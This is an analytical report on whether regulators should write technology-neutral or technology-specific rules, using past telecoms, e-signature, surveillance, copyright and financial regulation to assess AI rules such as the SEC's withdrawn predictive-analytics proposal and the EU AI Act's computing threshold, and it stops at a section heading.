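# Technology-Neutral Rules versus AI-Specific Rules in Past Regulatory Practice

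## What makes a rule technology-neutral or technology-specific

Regulators can respond to a new technology with technology-neutral rules, which apply whatever technology people use, or with technology-specific rules, which are written for that technology. For example, mobile networks on neighbouring radio frequencies can interfere with each other's signals. A regulator can cap the interference an operator may cause and let the operator choose its equipment. Or it can require every operator to use one transmission standard, as European authorities did in the 1990s with GSM, the standard for second-generation phones. Maxwell and Bourreau (2015) use both examples in *Technology Neutrality in Internet, Telecoms and Data Protection Regulation*, and note that the GSM requirement also served to create a European market for handsets.

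The cap on interference is a technology-neutral rule because it applies to an activity, function or effect regardless of the technology used. The GSM requirement is a technology-specific rule, meaning one that either applies because someone uses a named technology, technique or technical measure, or prescribes one. An AI-specific rule is a technology-specific rule that applies because someone uses artificial intelligence or a subset of it, such as machine learning. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example.

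Financial, medical and data-protection regulators have been choosing between technology-neutral and technology-specific rules for about fifty years, as automation spread through record-keeping, securities trading, lending and diagnosis. Legislatures now face the same choice over AI, including AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks and take actions instead of only producing outputs for a person to use. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) cites a tracker that listed more than 150 AI bills in one two-year term of the US Congress, and argues that most AI-specific laws are a mistake because the general law of fraud, contract and injury already addresses the same problems. That is partly a claim about how the two kinds of rule perform in practice, which can be checked against past regulation.

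### Scope, content and unit of measurement

A rule can be technology-specific in its scope, its content or its unit of measurement. Scope is whom or what the rule covers. For example, an old US statute let the government seize wagons that carried liquor into places where liquor was illegal. Content is what the rule makes people do, such as use GSM, a mobile phone standard. An example of a technology-specific unit is the order-to-trade ratio, on which some trading charges depend. It is the number of messages a trader sends to an exchange (orders, changes and cancellations) divided by the number of completed trades, so it only makes sense where orders travel as countable messages.

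Rules that cover every technology often still treat technologies differently. Since 2002, regulators applying European telecoms law have used the same test for every kind of network. They define a market, look for a dominant firm and impose a remedy if competition is failing. But the remedies often differ by technology. As Maxwell and Bourreau describe, regulators may make the owner of a copper telephone network open its lines to rivals and ask nothing similar of other networks. Mobile operators mostly escape regulation of their retail services because regulators treat mobile and fixed lines as separate markets.

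A rule's units of measurement can tie it to a technology it doesn't name. The engineers who divide up the radio spectrum choose the size of each block and of the empty guard bands between blocks with one or more technologies in mind, so a licence that names no technology may still suit only a few.

Drafters who don't want a rule's scope to depend on technology usually use a functional trigger, a test based on what a system does or may do (such as initiate payments) rather than how it is built. For example, the Uniform Commercial Code, a model business law that every US state has adopted, long defined "signed" as including "any symbol" that a party adopts "with present intention to authenticate a writing" (quoted in *E-Signatures*, a 2001 *Houston Law Review* article). A rubber stamp can meet that test as well as ink can. A carve-out instead makes a neutral rule partly specific by expressly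 excluding a technology or use that the rule would otherwise cover.

### Principles and prescriptive rules

Drafters separately choose how open-ended to make a rule. A principle, such as a requirement for "reasonable controls", leaves its content to be settled by whoever applies it. A prescriptive rule, such as a numerical limit, has content that its drafters fixed in advance. Either kind can be technology-neutral or technology-specific, and real law contains all four combinations.

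Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans unfair and deceptive practices, is a neutral principle, and Maxwell and Bourreau give it as an example of a rule that a regulator can carry over to new business models. The general rule of validity in the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, now in the U.S. Code's *Electronic Records and Signatures in Commerce*, is neutral and prescriptive because it forbids anyone to deny a signature legal effect solely because it is electronic. The rule mentions electronic form only to forbid discrimination against it, and the method of signing makes no difference. The Framework Directive (*Directive 2002/21/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2002), which made neutrality European policy, also contains a specific principle. One article has governments encourage the owners of software interfaces for digital interactive television to share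 technical information on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms". The GSM requirement is specific and prescriptive.

| | Principle | Prescriptive rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology-neutral** | FTC Act, section 5: no unfair or deceptive practices | E-SIGN Act: no denying a signature effect solely because it is electronic |
| **Technology-specific** | Framework Directive, article 18: fair and reasonable terms for access to digital-television interfaces | GSM requirement for European mobile operators |

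Much of the debate conflates how broadly a rule applies with how detailed its wording is, but an argument against detailed rules does not by itself support technology-neutral ones. In its 1997 *Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, the Clinton White House objected separately to technology-specific rules and to "inflexible and highly prescriptive" ones, both times because the technology was changing fast. Dickinson praises general-purpose law for its "generality, stability, and adaptability", but generality is a matter of scope, while adaptability comes mostly from open wording. A numerical cap on radio interference is general, but somebody has to change the number when radios improve. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to keep effective risk controls. That requirement can cover software nobody had imagined when legislators adopted it, but it does not apply to a trader who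 does the same damage by hand.

### How neutrality became a policy

Technology-neutral drafting is old, but governments began to announce it as a policy only in the late twentieth century. Maxwell and Bourreau trace one origin of the policy to American regulatory reform in the 1980s. Reformers preferred performance standards, which state the result a company must achieve, to design standards, which require a technology chosen by the regulator. They argued that design standards become outdated quickly, exclude competing solutions and give strong companies something to lobby for. In 2011, President Obama still directed agencies by executive order to use performance standards where feasible.

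Electronic commerce made the idea of technology neutrality popular. Some early electronic-signature laws, beginning with Utah's in 1995, were written for one technique, the digital signature made with public-key cryptography. In 1997 the Clinton White House warned that attempts to regulate online business were "likely to be outmoded by the time they are finally enacted", especially technology-specific ones. The warning was part of a wider argument for leaving the internet to the private sector, and neutrality is still partly associated with deregulation. A statement at a U.S. Senate hearing, held while Congress was considering electronic authentication, drew a more careful distinction between the "technology neutral framework" then under discussion and the technical specifications that industry would need in any case.

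Congress passed the E-SIGN Act in June 2000. A state that wanted its own law on electronic signatures could adopt a uniform model act or write alternative procedures. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, those procedures may not require a specific technology or give one "greater legal status or effect". States may still choose a technology when they are the buyer, and the U.S. Code has an exception, under the heading "Performance standards", for agency rules on the accuracy and integrity of records.

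In Europe, the pressure for technology-neutral rules came from convergence, as telephone, cable and mobile networks that had each had their own rules started to carry the same services. The Framework Directive of 2002 put them under a common framework and required member states to ensure that their regulators "take the utmost account of the desirability of making regulations technologically neutral". Regulators had to weigh neutrality but could still depart from it. According to the preamble, neutral regulation neither imposes a particular type of technology nor discriminates in its favour, but the same recital allowed proportionate steps to promote digital television. Amendments in 2009 made neutrality the normal condition of spectrum licences. An operator with an old GSM licence could now, in theory, run a fourth-generation network on the same frequencies, though it still had to ask the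 regulator first. A successor replaced the directive in December 2020.

Academics had begun to examine the idea critically by then. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treated it as one of the stock one-liners of information-technology policy and set out its possible meanings. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, observed that its supporters used the term "in a number of divergent senses". Maxwell and Bourreau later identified three meanings: companies may choose how to meet a standard, the same principles apply across technologies, and regulators do not pick winners.

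A deeper disagreement is whether neutrality is a property of a rule's text or of its effects. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) argued that it depends on effects. In their view, neutral regulation may influence which technologies succeed but may not pre-empt the market's decision, so nobody can tell whether a policy is neutral without an economic analysis of what it does. The spectrum blocks lend their view some support. But if good effects are part of the definition, we can no longer ask whether neutral rules have better effects than specific ones. To compare track records, it is more useful to classify rules by what they cover, prescribe and count, and to measure their effects separately.

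### Where the technical detail sits

Technical detail can enter the law at several levels. A legislature passes a statute, and an agency makes binding regulations under it. In the EU, however, a "regulation" is a law that binds directly in every member state, while a "directive" sets results that each state writes into national law. Guidance is a regulator's published view of good practice or of existing law, and usually does not bind in itself. In supervision, officials continually inspect firms and can press a bank, for example, to change its practice without publishing anything new.

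A technology-neutral law often relies on quite specific supporting standards or examples. The Framework Directive required the European Commission to publish a list of technical standards, whose use governments were to encourage. The Commission could make a standard compulsory where networks or services failed to work together, and had to remove one from the list if it concluded that the standard was "hampering technological development". Maxwell and Bourreau describe a milder arrangement, in which a neutral regulation gives examples of technologies that will satisfy it but allows others. This helps small companies most, because a performance standard alone can leave them unsure what to buy.

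Moving detail from statutes into guidance has drawbacks. Dickinson argues that formal rulemaking in the United States has become so slow and legally risky that agencies increasingly avoid it and use guidance and informal enforcement instead, with less transparency and less democratic control. Moving detail into guidance also makes rules harder to compare, because a one-line neutral statute with eighty pages of guidance may feel much like a specific rule to the firm that has to comply.

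### Five tests of whether a rule held up

A rule can hold up in one respect and fail in another, so it helps to keep five tests apart.

Coverage is whether a rule applies to the systems that cause the harm it targets and not to others. One can assess it by counting how many known incidents fell within the rule and how many harmless systems it also caught. The wagon statute's coverage was too narrow. In 1916 a federal court in Montana held that the government could not seize an automobile under it. Crootof and Ard point out in *Structuring Techlaw* that a court reading the statute for its purpose rather than its literal words could have ruled the other way, so coverage depends partly on who interprets the rule. Neutral rules tend to look good on this test because on paper they apply to everything, but that breadth can also be a fault. Maxwell and Bourreau warn that regulators with a neutral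 mandate may be tempted to intervene in new markets before anyone has shown a lasting problem there.

Durability is how long a rule keeps working without amendment, carve-out or non-enforcement, measured in years from adoption to the first of those events. It is probably the most misleading of the five measures. A rule may last because nobody enforces it, or because the agency finds the procedure for changing it too burdensome, which is common according to Dickinson. A rule that is amended every few years may also work better than one that has been neglected.

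Compliance and enforcement can be judged from inspection findings, cases and penalties, but a low number of cases might mean either that firms obey or that nobody is checking. The count also depends on the type of rule. An inspector can see at once whether a required component is present, whereas checking a required result may take testing and expert judgement. A rule about components may therefore produce more recorded breaches than a rule about results, even if firms obey both equally well. Maxwell and Bourreau note that performance standards can cost more to verify, and may be the wrong choice where verification is difficult and the danger great, as in nuclear safety.

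A rule's effect on the harm it targets matters most and is the hardest to establish. The best test is to compare the rate of harm before and after the rule, and against a similar market without it, but often no such market exists. For example, mobile telephony grew in Europe after Europe imposed GSM, but Maxwell and Bourreau leave open whether voluntary standards would have done better. The effect on rare harms is even harder to establish, because ten years without an incident may reflect a good rule or luck.

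Cost includes what firms spend on compliance, what the regulator spends on checking, and the value of what people decide not to build. Budgets and surveys measure the first two reasonably well. Evidence on the third often comes from parties with a stake in the answer. For example, several established European telecoms operators complained that uncertainty over access rules for new fibre networks was holding back their investment. They may have been right, but they stood to gain from the remedy under discussion, a "regulatory holiday" for such networks.

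## The arguments for each choice and the costs they turn on

Legislators who prefer technology-neutral rules seldom explain why. When Paul Ohm, an American law professor, wrote about surveillance law for Texas Law Review's *Law at the Intersection of National Security, Privacy, and Technology* (2010), he had to assemble the best case for neutrality himself before criticising it. He found three arguments: a neutral rule applies equally to similar technologies, it keeps working when technology changes, and it spares legislators technical judgements they may be poorly equipped to make. According to Ohm, Reed had listed similar aims, along with encouraging people to develop and adopt the technology. Telecoms regulators would add that the state should not favour one technique over another.

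### Longevity

The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 set different procedures for intercepting radio and wire communications. By 2006, officials were complaining that phone companies had moved most long-distance calls from satellites to fibre-optic cables. An intelligence agency faced serious hurdles to intercepting a foreigner's call if it travelled by cable, and almost none if it travelled by satellite. Congress dropped the distinction for foreign targets abroad, temporarily in 2007 and then again in 2008.

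The history behind that complaint may have been wrong. David Kris, later the Justice Department's head of national security, found that both satellites and cables carried many transoceanic calls around 1978. If so, Congress may have had a good reason to separate radio from wire. Ohm could not establish which version was right, but he suspected that Congress had trusted the principle of neutrality too much to look into the question closely.

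Neutral wording can last as technology changes. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an American law against hacking, defines a computer by listing several kinds of device and adding any "other high speed data processing device". In 2005 a federal appeals court read this to include every mobile phone and iPod. But a rule that lasts may also come to cover technologies its drafters never considered. In 1994 Congress required telecommunications carriers to make their systems easy to wiretap, after hearings that dealt almost entirely with digital telephone switches. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the duty to broadband and internet calling, over the objections of libraries and universities, and a court upheld it. The rule lasted, but whether it covered the right services depends on whether broadband wiretapping needed the same duty, a question Congress had barely discussed.

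Lyria Bennett Moses's *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007) separates four legal problems that new technology causes: the technology may need a law of its own, people may be unsure how existing law applies to it, existing rules may be too broad or too narrow, and rules may become obsolete. Neutral drafting helps with obsolescence and with rules that are too narrow. It does nothing for a technology that needs its own law, and it can make uncertainty and excessive breadth worse.

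Ohm even treats obsolescence as an advantage. Legislators sometimes give a law an expiry date to force a review, but they can only guess the right date. A technology-specific law lapses when people move to a new technology, which is roughly when the facts behind the law have changed. Ohm calls this a technology sunset. His example is a statute on monitoring whom people communicate with. It once covered only devices that recorded the "numbers dialed" on a telephone line, so Congress had to reopen the subject when people moved to the internet.

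The idea depends on what other protections remain when the law lapses. In surveillance, the Fourth Amendment still bars unreasonable searches, and phone companies that fear lawsuits resist unusual requests. Ohm acknowledges that these background rules are themselves technology-neutral and that Congress should eventually replace the lapsed law. In a field with no comparable background rule, companies would be free of the duty until legislators acted. A law can also lapse too soon. In 2002 Congress ordered reports on an FBI internet-monitoring tool, which it identified by model name as DCS-1000 or any later version. Ohm thinks naming the model was a mistake and would have used a term one or two steps more general, such as "packet-capture device".

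### Equal treatment and favoured techniques

Defenders of neutrality most often appeal to equal treatment, but that argument works only if the technologies are alike in the respects that matter. American border agents may search a traveller's papers without suspicion. The law professor Nathan Sales argued that neutrality called for the same rule for laptops, while civil-liberties groups replied that a laptop holds so much personal material that it is more like a home than a notepad. Settling this dispute requires comparing the privacy risks of the two searches. Ohm objects that after that comparison, an appeal to neutrality adds nothing and counts the same consideration twice.

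This seems logically right, but a presumption of neutrality still has a practical use because it determines who must produce the evidence. That may be useful when a well-funded company wants an exemption for its own product.

The case against favouring a technique is clearest in emissions trading, which *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) cites as a typical technology-neutral policy. It gives companies a reason to emit less carbon and lets them choose how. The case is weaker when the government has a legitimate preference among techniques. For example, a regulator that wants AI systems to be explainable may have to discourage large neural networks that nobody can explain.

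Neutral rules can also favour established technologies. Greenberg (2016), in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, argues that extending old liabilities to a new business model under American copyright law may protect companies whose business already fits the old rules. Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, replies that the law's neutrality is no pretence, since Congress deliberately chose to apply the same statute to old and new technologies. Both can be right, because Congress can intend equal treatment and still give established companies an advantage.

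### Vagueness and who resolves it

The open wording that makes a rule adaptable also leaves people less sure what it requires. Koops treats this as the central trade-off. He thinks legislation should avoid naming technologies only to the extent that it still provides enough legal certainty. That extent depends on the purpose of the rule, how quickly the technology is changing, how urgently people need certainty and how much room there is for interpretation. He suggests combining abstract and concrete rules at several levels of law and reviewing them periodically.

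Copyright law illustrates the drawbacks of technology-neutral rules. Napster, Aimster and Grokster all let people download music without paying the copyright owners, but courts found different grounds for holding them liable, partly because the systems had different designs. Greenberg also argues that Congress assumes a neutral statute needs no updating, so companies and copyright owners spend years in court over outdated wording. More specific wording might not help much, however. Linford points out that a statute divided into technology categories has an uncertain boundary around each one, and courts would have to compare every new product with several categories.

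Vague rules also give power to whoever interprets them. Supporters of neutrality often present this as an advantage, since legislators are not engineers. Ohm answers that in surveillance the power usually goes to the executive branch, which may understand the technology no better than Congress does and tends to expand its own authority. In the European Union, much of the power goes to private, industry-led standards bodies. The AI Act sets broad requirements for high-risk systems, and these bodies write the technical standards that companies use to show compliance. Ojanen worries that political choices about acceptable risk end up in technical documents that few people outside the industry see.

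How much this matters depends on who gets to decide what the rule requires. Surveillance is close to the worst case, because the officials who interpret the law are the ones it is supposed to restrain. A financial regulator deciding what counts as "reasonable controls" at a bank doesn't have that conflict, but a committee of bank employees writing the standard would. Ohm's argument therefore applies more directly to standards written by industry than to interpretation by an independent regulator.

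### Assumptions drawn from old technology

A rule may depend on a particular technology without naming it. The US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works in any medium "now known or later developed", but gives authors separate rights to copy a work, distribute it and perform it in public. Those were mostly separate activities in the days of printed books, vinyl records and broadcasting. On the internet, a single transmission can be both a stream and a download, which involve different rights.

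Greenberg compares Congress to a farmer who can imagine a sharper plough but not a combustion engine. Neutral drafting is supposed to let legislators cover a technology they can't predict. But they still can't know whether applying the rule to that technology will serve the rule's purpose. The film industry, for instance, fought Sony's Betamax video recorder and later came to rely on pre-recorded cassettes for a significant part of its income.

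Greenberg's solution is partly technology-specific. Authors would have a general right to exploit their work commercially, but only through listed categories of technology and their close equivalents. An agency would decide whether a new technology belonged to a category. The developer of a technology outside the categories could usually still use the work for a fee set by the agency. Linford doubts that this would remove old assumptions from the law, since a list of existing technologies may entrench them further. Copyright owners would also have to wait for the agency's decision to know whether they had a right. Linford would rather keep the neutral statute and have courts award something like Greenberg's fee, so that they don't have to choose between shutting a technology down and letting its developer use the work for free.

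They also agree on the danger of lobbying. When a neutral statute produces results that an industry dislikes, the industry may seek a special provision, such as the narrow licence that lets cable companies retransmit broadcasts. The law is then as vague as a neutral rule but also contains exceptions that help only the companies that asked for them.

### What it costs to be precise

Some of these disputes depend on when somebody works out what the law requires. Louis Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the classic economic analysis of that choice, compares laws by how precise they are, not by whether they are technology-neutral. Its "rules" and "standards" correspond to prescriptive rules and principles. A prescriptive rule costs more to write because its drafters have to find the answers in advance. A principle costs more to apply because companies, their advisers and the courts have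 to find the answers case by case. Prescriptive rules therefore make most sense where the same situation comes up often.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a prescriptive rule costs 10 to write and 1 each time somebody applies it, while a principle costs 2 to write and 1.5 to apply. With 100 applications over ten years, the rule costs 110 in total and the principle 152. The rule is cheaper whenever there are more than 16 applications. If lawmakers have to rewrite the rule as technology changes, each new version costs another 10. With five versions in the decade, including the first, the rule costs 150, slightly less than the principle. With six, it costs 160, which is more than the principle.

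The cost of mistakes can reverse the result. Suppose each wrong outcome costs 10, and the principle gives the wrong outcome in 4% of cases. The prescriptive rule is wrong in 2% of cases in its first year, and its error rate rises by two percentage points each year until somebody rewrites the rule, which returns the rate to 2%. There are ten applications every year.

| | Writing | Applying | Mistakes | Total |
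|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive rule, never rewritten** | 10 | 100 | 110 | 220 |
| **Prescriptive rule, rewritten after five years** | 20 | 100 | 60 | 180 |
| **Principle** | 2 | 150 | 40 | 192 |

The prescriptive rule is now the best option if somebody updates it once and the worst if nobody does, so the choice depends heavily on whether the responsible institution can make changes. If American agencies avoid formal rulemaking as much as Dickinson believes, the top row of the table is the realistic one for them, and principles look better. But principles can lose this advantage if officials apply them inconsistently. At an error rate of 10%, for example, the principle would cost 252, more than even the prescriptive rule that nobody updates.

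Neutrality affects these sums mainly by reducing the number of rules to write. Separate prescriptive rules for six technologies would cost 60 to write, while one neutral rule for all six would cost 10. But the technologies may differ so much that a single rule works badly for some of them, and five extra wrong outcomes would cancel the saving of 50.

### Three recent positions on AI

Dickinson argues, mainly from history and theory, that AI should be left mostly to general law, which judges develop case by case. New media from the printing press to comic books and video games have repeatedly caused fear and then restrictive laws. Economic theory suggests that well-organised companies will shape specialised rules to suit themselves, and that legislators cannot gather the detailed, scattered knowledge needed to write good rules for a fast-moving field.

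The history is good evidence that people overreact to new technology, but weaker evidence about how often technology-specific laws fail, because a list of panics leaves out the laws that worked. Dickinson also gives a current example, Mississippi's requirement that social-media platforms check users' ages. Of two small competitors to the major platforms, Bluesky stopped operating in the state and Mastodon said it did not have the means to comply. This shows that the law harmed competition, but not whether it protected any children. Companies can shape a neutral rule too, if they dominate the bodies that write the supporting standards.

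In *Beyond the False Dichotomy* (2026), Herbosch rejects two other divisions, one between rules for present and future AI and one between safety and innovation. He compares the AI Act with a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation in the United States, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025 and the Senate removed by 99 votes to 1. After examining how each would affect liability and discrimination law, Herbosch concludes that both would fail to achieve their own aims. Developers do not write out the steps a machine-learning system follows to reach a decision, so its outputs are often hard to predict or explain. A ban on new rules does not solve that problem, and sweeping ethical requirements do not meaningfully address it.

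Herbosch recommends adding a few narrow duties to existing areas of law, such as keeping good documentation and making clear who is accountable. The article is not about neutrality, but its proposal in effect combines both kinds of rules, with targeted duties supplying the information needed to apply general law. Its evidence is legal reasoning about how rules would apply, which can reveal a gap in the law but not how often the gap affects people or what the extra paperwork would cost.

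Ojanen studied nine policy documents on the AI Act, including the final text. The European Commission's original proposal regulated AI according to its use and did not address general-purpose models, which have no single use. Legislators later added duties for those models, with stricter ones for models trained with very large amounts of computing power. France, Germany and Italy objected that the Act should regulate applications of AI, not the technology itself. Ojanen accepts that the additions partly depart from technology neutrality, but finds that they made the Act more future-proof, because it would have been severely outdated without them.

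That conclusion relies on judging a law by whether its scope keeps up with new systems. The documents show what legislators managed to cover, and Ojanen concedes that the Act's actual resilience will depend on enforcement. Other writers dispute the test. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that a separate category for general-purpose models is inconsistent with regulating by risk. *The Future-Proof Fantasy of AI Regulation* rejects the aim of future-proofing altogether, arguing that AI develops through emergent properties that nobody can predict.

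The computing threshold is a technology-specific, prescriptive rule of the kind that usually ages badly. But it is unusually easy to update, because the Commission can change the number without passing a new law. Ojanen sees this flexibility as a democratic drawback, since the Commission can alter important parts of the Act without a full parliamentary debate. Ohm, by contrast, valued technology-specific laws because they force the legislature to debate the subject again.

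## How a rule defines the technology it covers

The AI Act's computing threshold is part of a scope definition. Most scope definitions are chains of conditions. For example, a rule might cover software that uses machine learning, helps decide who gets a loan and belongs to a bank. Each condition joined by "and" narrows the rule, and each alternative joined by "or" widens it. Exceptions then exclude some systems that meet every condition.

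A definition can include harmless tools, whose owners then pay for checks that protect nobody, or miss tools that cause the harm the rule is meant to prevent. Firms need to know whether a rule applies before anything goes wrong, so drafters have to choose a feature that people can see in advance, such as how the software works or what it is for, instead of just writing "harmful systems". No such feature matches the harm exactly.

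### The SEC's proposal on predictive analytics

In July 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed rules on conflicts of interest for stockbrokers and investment advisers that use software to deal with customers. Existing rules already required these firms to disclose, reduce or eliminate many conflicts, but the SEC worried that software could spread biased advice much faster than a human adviser. Its *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023) describes, as an example, an algorithm that drifts towards recommending whatever earns the firm most and reaches many customers at once through a chatbot and phone notifications.

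The new SEC duties applied only if a firm used "covered technology" in an "investor interaction". Covered technology meant any "analytical, technological, or computational function, algorithm, model, correlation matrix, or similar method" that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". Investor interactions included giving customers information, advertising to them and trading on their behalf.

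| Tool | Predicts or guides investment behaviour or outcomes? | Investor interaction? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet that uses past market returns to recommend a mix of assets | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recommendation engine that tailors investments to each customer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Web page showing a customer's balance and past performance | No | Yes | No |
| Software that routes customers' orders | Possibly | No | No |

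The rule would have treated a spreadsheet with a few formulas the same as a recommendation engine containing a large neural network, even if a human adviser passed on the result in a meeting. For each covered tool, the firm would have had to look for conflicts of interest, decide whether any put its interests ahead of the customer's, and eliminate those that did or neutralise their effect. It would also have needed written procedures, yearly reviews and records.

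The SEC called the proposal "technology neutral" because it did not tell firms which technologies to use. A law firm writing on JD Supra similarly found everything except the definition technology-agnostic. But the scope was technology-specific in a weak sense, since the extra duties applied only when a firm used an analytical or computational method. An adviser who gave the same biased advice from personal judgement would have faced only the existing rules.

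Industry groups objected mainly to the breadth of the definition in the SEC's proposed rule on predictive data analytics. The Investment Company Institute (2023), which represents investment funds, warned that the SEC could ban technology "as simple as a spreadsheet". The Financial Technology Association's *FTA Raises Major Concerns with SEC’s Overly Broad Predictive Data Analytics Rule* added that the proposal duplicated existing rules. Lawyers Callcott, Baris and Kleiman, in *SEC’s New Rules on Use of Data Analytics*, also thought the proposal covered far more than its title suggested. The law firm Willkie thought it might cover a private equity adviser's financial model in Excel.

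A firm would have had to give up a spreadsheet only if it put the firm's interests first and the firm could not remove or neutralise the conflict, so "ban" is an overstatement. The complaint about cost was reasonable, though, because the firm would have had to examine and document every covered spreadsheet to check for such conflicts.

The SEC answered that a broad definition would remain useful as technology developed. State securities regulators had made a similar argument in 2021, when the SEC asked for views on the design of trading apps. They wanted guidance to focus on how technologies affect investors' behaviour and not be limited to particular features. Their letter supports the general approach, but it predates this definition.

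The work a broad definition creates depends on what firms must do with each tool it covers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm has 1,000 tools, of which 20 are harmful because they steer customers towards products that pay the firm more. A definition limited to machine learning covers 12 of the harmful tools and 100 harmless ones. A definition like the SEC's covers all 20 and 700 harmless ones. If each covered tool needs a five-hour review, the narrow definition requires 560 hours and the broad one 3,600, or 380 extra hours for each additional harmful tool found. But if a half-hour check is enough to clear a harmless tool, the firm can check all 720 tools and fully review the 20 harmful ones in 460 hours.

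One alternative the SEC considered would have spared firms from evaluating and testing tools that use large datasets if they had no reason to believe the data favoured the firm. This would have kept the broad scope and reduced the work, but a firm might have found no reason for concern simply because it hadn't looked carefully.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025. The withdrawal notice, also titled *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), states that the agency did not intend to issue a final rule and would need a new proposal to return to the subject. The withdrawal is weak evidence against the definition, because the SEC withdrew 13 other proposals the same day, on subjects such as the custody of clients' assets, cybersecurity and environmental disclosures. According to the law firm Proskauer, most observers had already doubted that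 the commission's new leadership would adopt them. Because the rule never took effect, nobody knows how many harmful tools it would have caught.

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, avoided defining AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, notes with approval that FINRA's Regulatory Notice 24-09 on AI created no new obligations and referred firms to the technology-neutral rules they already had to follow. A notice that creates no obligations can't extend them to ordinary spreadsheets by mistake, but it also can't fill a gap in the existing rules. The SEC's main conduct rule for brokers, for instance, applies to recommendations, and the trading app Robinhood had argued that it did not apply to customers who choose their own investments. The SEC's proposal would have covered game-like prompts and personalised alerts even when they did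 not amount to a recommendation.

### The AI Act's move from uses to models

The use-based scheme that the European Commission proposed in 2021 regulated three levels of risk (unacceptable, high and limited), according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service.

The final Act defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The definition excludes some simpler software. During the negotiations, governments and AI companies pressed for a narrower definition based on machine learning, which they thought would give more legal certainty. Supporters of the broad definition replied that a narrow one would miss other systems that could threaten people's rights.

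This dispute mattered less because most of the heavy duties depend on further conditions. A system is high-risk if it has a listed use in a field such as education, law enforcement or migration, unless it performs only a narrow procedural task that doesn't affect the decision. It is also high-risk if it is a safety component of certain products that need an outside assessment. A program that grades exams can therefore be high-risk whether it uses a neural network or hand-written logic, while a similar program that recommends films is not.

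A rule that lists the uses it covers suits predictive models, because developers build each one for a single task. To predict whether applicants will repay a loan, a developer trains a model on past applicants and tests it on others whose outcomes are known. A regulator can repeat the test and check whether the model treats some groups worse than others. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (Wang and Barocas, 2025) explains why such rules work badly for generative models. Developers usually train a language model to predict missing words in huge amounts of text. The same model can then screen job applicants, write children's stories or draft computer code, and each use carries different risks.

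A regulator could test a general-purpose model's overall abilities, but those tests often resemble exams more than real work, and their results only loosely predict how the model will perform in a particular job. Another company may also change the model's behaviour through further training or different instructions. The original developer may not know what the model will be used for, and the company using it may not know how it was built. US bank regulators left generative AI out of their guidance on models, while EU legislators added separate duties for developers of general-purpose models.

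All these developers must provide technical documentation and a summary of their training data, with some exceptions for openly released models. Those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Under the provision set out in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have the capabilities that put it in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations such as additions and multiplications).

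A common estimate of these operations is six times the number of parameters (the values a model learns) times the number of word fragments in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion word fragments takes about 9 × 10^24 operations to train, just below the threshold. A model with 120 billion parameters and the same training text takes about 1.08 × 10^25, just above the threshold, though the two models might have very similar abilities.

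The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the computing-power threshold was meant to single out the most advanced models. At the time, training a model that met it cost an estimated tens of millions of euros. Wang and Barocas object that computing power is easy to measure but often a poor proxy for harm. They would regulate uses and effects, and rely on technical measures sparingly. The best argument for the threshold is that it identifies a developer before anyone has chosen a use for the model. It may even apply before a public release, since *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns that models kept inside a company can still fall under the Act.

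### Keeping the threshold up to date

A computing threshold can become too broad and too narrow at the same time. As chips get cheaper, more developers can afford 10^25 operations, so a threshold set there starts to cover ordinary models. Better training methods also let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations, so capable models can fall below the threshold. If efficiency doubled every year, for example, a model that took 2 × 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take only 2.5 × 10^24 by 2026. Raising the threshold would exclude some ordinary models, but it would also exclude more of these efficient ones.

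Article 51 requires the Commission to update the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but this has been slow. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the classification. The Commission planned to brief governments that September.

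In early 2026, the Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for the year but set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to an internal note reported in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That choice may be a mistake, because better criteria could help to identify capable models that need little computing power. By April, the Commission had not committed to a new threshold, although Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to exceed the existing one within months.

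Experts thus considered the threshold outdated before the Commission could enforce the rules that depended on it. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, shortly after the Commission issued the guidelines described in Reuters' *AI models with systemic risks given pointers on how to comply* (2025). A year later, the Commission gained the power to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

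The Commission can also add high-risk uses to the Act's list, but only within fields the list already covers. Its powers run for five years and renew automatically unless the Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states' governments, objects. Either institution can also block an individual change, normally within three months. The powers listed in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, do not include changing the basic definition of an AI system or the list of banned practices, so those changes require legislation.

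### The digital omnibus and the late standards

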